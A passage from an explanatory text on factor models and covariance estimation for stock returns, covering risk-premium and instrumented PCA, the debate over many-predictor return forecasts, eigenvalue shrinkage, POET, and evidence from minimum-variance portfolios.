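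### Adding average returns to the criterion

Factor models of shares usually aim to explain why some shares earn more on average than others. Ross's arbitrage pricing theory implies that an asset's expected excess return equals its loadings times the average returns, or premia, on the factors. PCA does not use this relationship, because it subtracts the average return from each series and uses only variances and covariances. It can therefore miss a factor that earns a high premium but affects few shares.

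Factors that affect only some shares may be common. Uematsu and Yamagata regressed the monthly returns of 451 shares in the S&P 500 on five well-known factors. The market factor was statistically significant for 446 shares, but the factors for company size, value, profitability and investment were each significant for only 62 to 126.

Lettau and Pelger (2018), in *Estimating Latent Asset-Pricing Factors*, therefore choose factors and loadings to minimise

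average squared unexplained variation + (1 + g) × average squared pricing error,

where the pricing error is the part of an asset's average return that its loadings do not explain, and the analyst chooses the weight g. The method, risk-premium PCA, has three steps:

1. Compute X′X/T + g·x̄x̄′, where X holds the excess returns and x̄ is the list of their averages.
2. Take the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues as the loadings.
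3. Regress each month's returns on the loadings to obtain that month's factors.

Setting g to −1 gives ordinary PCA. A larger g treats a factor with variance s² and mean m as if its variance were s² + (1 + g)m². Suppose two uncorrelated factors have orthogonal loadings of equal size. The first has a monthly variance of 6 and earns no premium, while the second has a variance of 4 and earns 0.5 per cent a month. Ordinary PCA ranks the first factor higher. Setting g to 10 raises the second factor's effective variance to 4 + 11 × 0.25 = 6.75, so it ranks first.

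The weight also amplifies sampling errors in the average returns. Lettau and Pelger show that too large a weight reduces accuracy only slightly if the factors are strong, but too small a weight can leave a weak factor undetected. They therefore prefer large weights.

They applied the method to 55 years of monthly returns on 370 portfolios, formed by sorting shares into tenths by characteristics that earlier research had linked to returns. They measured performance by the Sharpe ratio, the average excess return divided by its standard deviation. The best combination of five factors from the method had more than twice the Sharpe ratio of five ordinary principal components, both in and out of sample. The method also gave smaller out-of-sample pricing errors and explained about as much of the variation in returns.

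The out-of-sample comparison between the two methods is fair because both used the same portfolios. But it exaggerates what an investor could have earned, since many of the sorting characteristics became known only because they had worked during those 55 years. Such factor portfolios also require frequent trading, and trading costs would reduce their returns.

### Letting loadings follow characteristics

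PCA gives each share fixed loadings, but a small, fast-growing company may become a large, stable one. Bryan Kelly, Seth Pruitt and Yinan Su addressed this in their 2019 paper *Characteristics Are Covariances*. Their method, instrumented PCA, makes the loadings depend on what is known about the company at the time:

rᵢₜ₊₁ = (zᵢₜ′Γ)Fₜ₊₁ + eᵢₜ₊₁.

Here rᵢₜ₊₁ is the share's excess return, zᵢₜ lists its characteristics, such as size and past returns, and Γ is a table of coefficients that is the same for all shares and dates. For example, if size runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and a loading equals 1 − 0.6 × size, the loading falls from 1.24 to 0.76 when a company's size grows from −0.4 to 0.4.

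The estimator minimises the sum of squared errors by alternating between two regressions:

1. Start with a guess for Γ, for instance from the principal components of portfolios weighted by each characteristic.
2. Compute every share's loadings from Γ. For each month, regress returns across shares on these loadings to get the factors.
3. Pool all shares and months, and regress returns on the products of characteristics and factors to get a new Γ.
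4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

With 36 characteristics, a constant and five factors, Γ has only 185 entries, even though the sample contains more than 12,000 US shares from 1962 to 2014. A newly listed share gets loadings as soon as its characteristics are known, whereas ordinary PCA needs the share's past returns to estimate them.

Kelly, Pruitt and Su found that five factors explained about 19 per cent of the variation in individual monthly returns. This figure uses the factors' values in the same month, so it measures how well the model describes common movements. Forecasts that used the factors' averages instead explained about 0.7 per cent. Both figures were nearly as high when the model was estimated on past data only.

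Once the model had five factors, the characteristics no longer predicted returns significantly except through the loadings. Ten of the 36 characteristics accounted for almost all of the model's accuracy. This supports, but does not prove, the view that characteristics predict returns because they measure exposure to common risks. Flexible factors can also absorb mispricing that affects many similar shares at once. As with the 370 portfolios, researchers already knew that many of these characteristics had predicted past returns.

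### Expanding the predictors instead of compressing them

All these methods reduce many variables to a few factors. In *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (2024), Kelly, Semyon Malamud and Kangying Zhou argued for using many more variables instead. They took 15 standard predictors of the US stock market and generated up to 12,000 new ones by applying sine and cosine functions to random combinations of them. They then fitted a ridge regression to as few as twelve months of returns. A strategy that invested in the market according to these forecasts generally did better as the number of predictors rose. According to their theory, this can happen because extra terms let the model approximate an unknown non-linear relationship more closely, while the ridge penalty limits the error from estimating so many coefficients.

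Stefan Nagel disputed the interpretation of the empirical result in *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (2025). With 12,000 predictors and twelve observations, a ridge forecast is a weighted sum of the twelve past returns, with more weight on months whose predictors resemble today's. Most predictors change slowly, so these are usually the recent months, and the forecast is close to an average that favours recent returns. It also shrinks towards zero when the predictors are volatile. The strategy therefore buys after the market has risen and invests less in turbulent times, which happened to work well over the historical sample.

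Nagel tested this explanation on artificial data in which high returns tended to be followed by low ones. A method that learned from the data should have reversed its strategy, but the tested method kept following recent returns and performed badly. This does not refute the theory, since a large model may still learn something useful from a longer sample. But success with twelve-month windows is poor evidence that a model has learned from the data, and it gives forecasters little reason to abandon factors.

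### Why an optimised portfolio looks safer than it is

An investor who wants the lowest-variance portfolio of 500 shares needs estimates of 125,250 variances and covariances. The sample covariance matrix provides them, but its eigenvalues are more spread out than the true ones. Johnstone and Paul give an example in which the true eigenvalues are evenly spaced between 5 and 25, but the sample eigenvalues range from below 1 to above 50. The downward bias in the small eigenvalues harms this investor more than the upward bias in the large ones.

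Suppose all true eigenvalues are 1 and gamma is 0.25. The smallest sample eigenvalue is then about 0.25. The corresponding combination of shares appears to have a variance of 0.25, but its true variance is 1, like that of any other combination of equal length. A program that minimises sample variance puts large weights on such combinations.

Let V be the lowest variance a portfolio could achieve if the true covariances were known. When returns are normally distributed and independent over time, and γ is below 1, the portfolio chosen with the sample matrix in a large panel appears to have a variance of (1 − γ)V, but its actual variance is V/(1 − γ). This holds for any true covariance matrix. The table assumes 500 shares and a lowest possible volatility of 10 per cent a year.

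| Days of data | Gamma | Volatility predicted from the sample | Actual volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 9.5% | 10.5% |
| 2,000 | 0.25 | 8.7% | 11.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.50 | 7.1% | 14.1% |
| 625 | 0.80 | 4.5% | 22.4% |

With four years of daily data, the investor takes twice the risk that the sample covariance matrix indicates. When there are more shares than days of data, the matrix implies that some portfolios have no risk.

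### Shrinking the eigenvalues

In 2004, Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf proposed moving every sample eigenvalue the same fraction of the way towards the average eigenvalue, leaving the eigenvectors unchanged. They derived the fraction that minimises the expected squared error of the estimated matrix. If a is the average of the true eigenvalues and b their variance, the fraction is approximately γa²/(b + γa²) for normal data, so it is larger when the sample is noisier.

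This works less well when one factor dominates. Suppose that 500 standardised shares have one true eigenvalue of 100 and 499 of 0.8, and that the sample covers 1,000 days. The large eigenvalue makes b about 20, so the best fraction is less than 3 per cent. Shrinkage then raises the smallest sample eigenvalue only from about 0.07 to 0.09, still far below the true value of 0.8. Shrinking towards a matrix that already contains a market factor avoids this problem. Ledoit and Wolf did this in 2003 for US shares from 1972 to 1995. Their portfolios had significantly lower out-of-sample variance than those built with several other estimators, including multifactor models.

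In later work, Ledoit and Wolf corrected each eigenvalue separately. The ideal replacement for a sample eigenvalue is the true variance of the combination of shares that its eigenvector defines. In the earlier example of a single spike with a true eigenvalue of 3 and gamma equal to 1, the first sample eigenvalue is 4.5, but its eigenvector is 45 degrees from the true one. The combination it defines has a true variance of 2, so the best replacement is below even the true eigenvalue. One way to estimate this variance is to compute the eigenvector from part of the sample and measure the combination's variance in the rest. Ledoit and Wolf instead infer the corrections from the distribution of all the sample eigenvalues.

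David Donoho, Matan Gavish and Iain Johnstone showed in 2018 that the best replacement depends on the purpose, and derived formulas for 26 measures of error in the spiked model. In the same example, the best replacement is 2 for minimising the squared errors in the covariances, 3 for limiting the worst error in the variance of any combination, and 1.5 for minimising the squared errors in the inverse of the matrix. For a minimum-variance portfolio, Ledoit and Wolf's 2017 analysis also leads to 2, provided that the portfolio's constraints are unrelated to the eigenvectors. Requiring the weights to sum to one may violate this condition, because the market eigenvector is close to equal weights. In that case, the eigenvector correction that Goldberg and Kercheval studied helps in a way that eigenvalue shrinkage cannot.

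### Factors plus a sparse remainder

A factor model suggests another way to reduce the number of estimates. If the idiosyncratic terms were uncorrelated, the analyst would need only the factors' part of the covariance matrix and one idiosyncratic variance per share. But two oil companies or two airlines usually move together for reasons that market-wide factors do not capture. Jianqing Fan, Yuan Liao and Martina Mincheva (2013) allow for this with an estimator known as POET:

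1. Extract the first few principal components and keep their contribution to the sample covariance matrix.
2. Compute the sample covariances of the residuals.
3. Keep the residual variances, but set small residual covariances to zero and, in the usual version, shrink the others towards zero.
4. Add the two parts.

In the version Choi uses to weight the series, the cut-off for a residual correlation is a constant times (√(ln N/T) + 1/√N). With N = 500 shares and T = 1,000 days, the sum in parentheses is 0.12. If cross-validation sets the constant at 0.5, the cut-off is 0.06, so a correlation of 0.30 between two airlines shrinks to 0.24 and one of 0.05 becomes zero.

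Discarding small correlations is risky if they come from a factor that the analyst has left out. Suppose that 50 shares have residual variances of 1 and pairwise residual correlations of 0.05. Thresholding would remove nearly all 1,225 correlations, and the residual variance of an equally weighted portfolio would appear to be 1/50 = 0.02, when it is actually 0.069. PCA could have found this factor, since its root of 3.45 is well above the detection threshold of 1.71. Keeping a doubtful component therefore seems safer than dropping it when forecasting risk, but in a return regression the extra component adds another coefficient to estimate.

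### Evidence from realised portfolio risk

One can test a covariance estimator by building the minimum-variance portfolio from past data, holding it for a month or so, and measuring how much its value fluctuates. In such tests on US shares, Ledoit and Wolf found in 2017 that correcting each eigenvalue individually gave consistently better results than moving all eigenvalues by the same fraction.

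Combining these methods seems to work even better. In 2021, Gianluca De Nard, Ledoit and Wolf put common factors, eigenvalue shrinkage and changing residual volatility into one estimator. In portfolios of up to 1,000 shares, their estimator did better overall than factor models with constant volatility, estimators that rely on sparsity, and dynamic models without factors.

Ravi Jagannathan and Tongshu Ma found in 2003 that if investors cannot sell shares short, the plain sample covariance matrix performs about as well as factor models and shrinkage. The restriction rules out the large offsetting positions through which errors in the small eigenvalues most hurt portfolio performance. Better covariance estimates therefore matter most to funds that take both long and short positions.

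### Why risk is easier to forecast than returns

Risk is easier to forecast than returns partly because volatility can be estimated more precisely than the average return. If the stock market's annual volatility is 16 per cent, its average annual return over 50 years has a standard error of 16/√50 = 2.3 percentage points. Daily data do not reduce this error, because the average return depends only on the prices at the start and end of the period. They do help in estimating volatility, which depends on every movement in between. One year of normally distributed daily returns gives a volatility estimate with a standard error of only 0.7 percentage points, which rises to 1.4 if returns have the heavy tails of a t distribution with five degrees of freedom.

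Victor DeMiguel, Lorenzo Garlappi and Raman Uppal calculated in 2009 that an investor who estimates both average returns and covariances from US data would need about 3,000 months of history to beat an equal split among 25 assets, and about 6,000 months for 50 assets. Many researchers therefore test covariance estimators on minimum-variance portfolios, which don't require return forecasts.

Return forecasts can be valuable even when they explain very little of the variance in returns. Suppose the market's monthly Sharpe ratio is 0.12. A forecast that explains 0.5 per cent of the variance of monthly returns would let an investor who adjusts their position each month raise the annual Sharpe ratio from about 0.42 to 0.48, before costs. With 50 years of data, however, a true explained share of 0.5 per cent corresponds to a t-statistic of only about 1.7, so the investor could not be confident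 that the predictor worked.

Risk forecasts are most likely to fail when the structure of the market changes. Uematsu and Yamagata estimated the strength of the leading factors in S&P 500 returns from ten-year windows. The first factor's strength stayed close to 1, but the strengths of the next three varied between 0.65 and 0.90. The second factor's strength rose sharply around the peak of the dot-com boom in March 2000, and the third's during the 2008 financial crisis. An investor who had estimated covariances in the calm years before 2008 would probably have overestimated how much diversification would protect the portfolio in the crisis.
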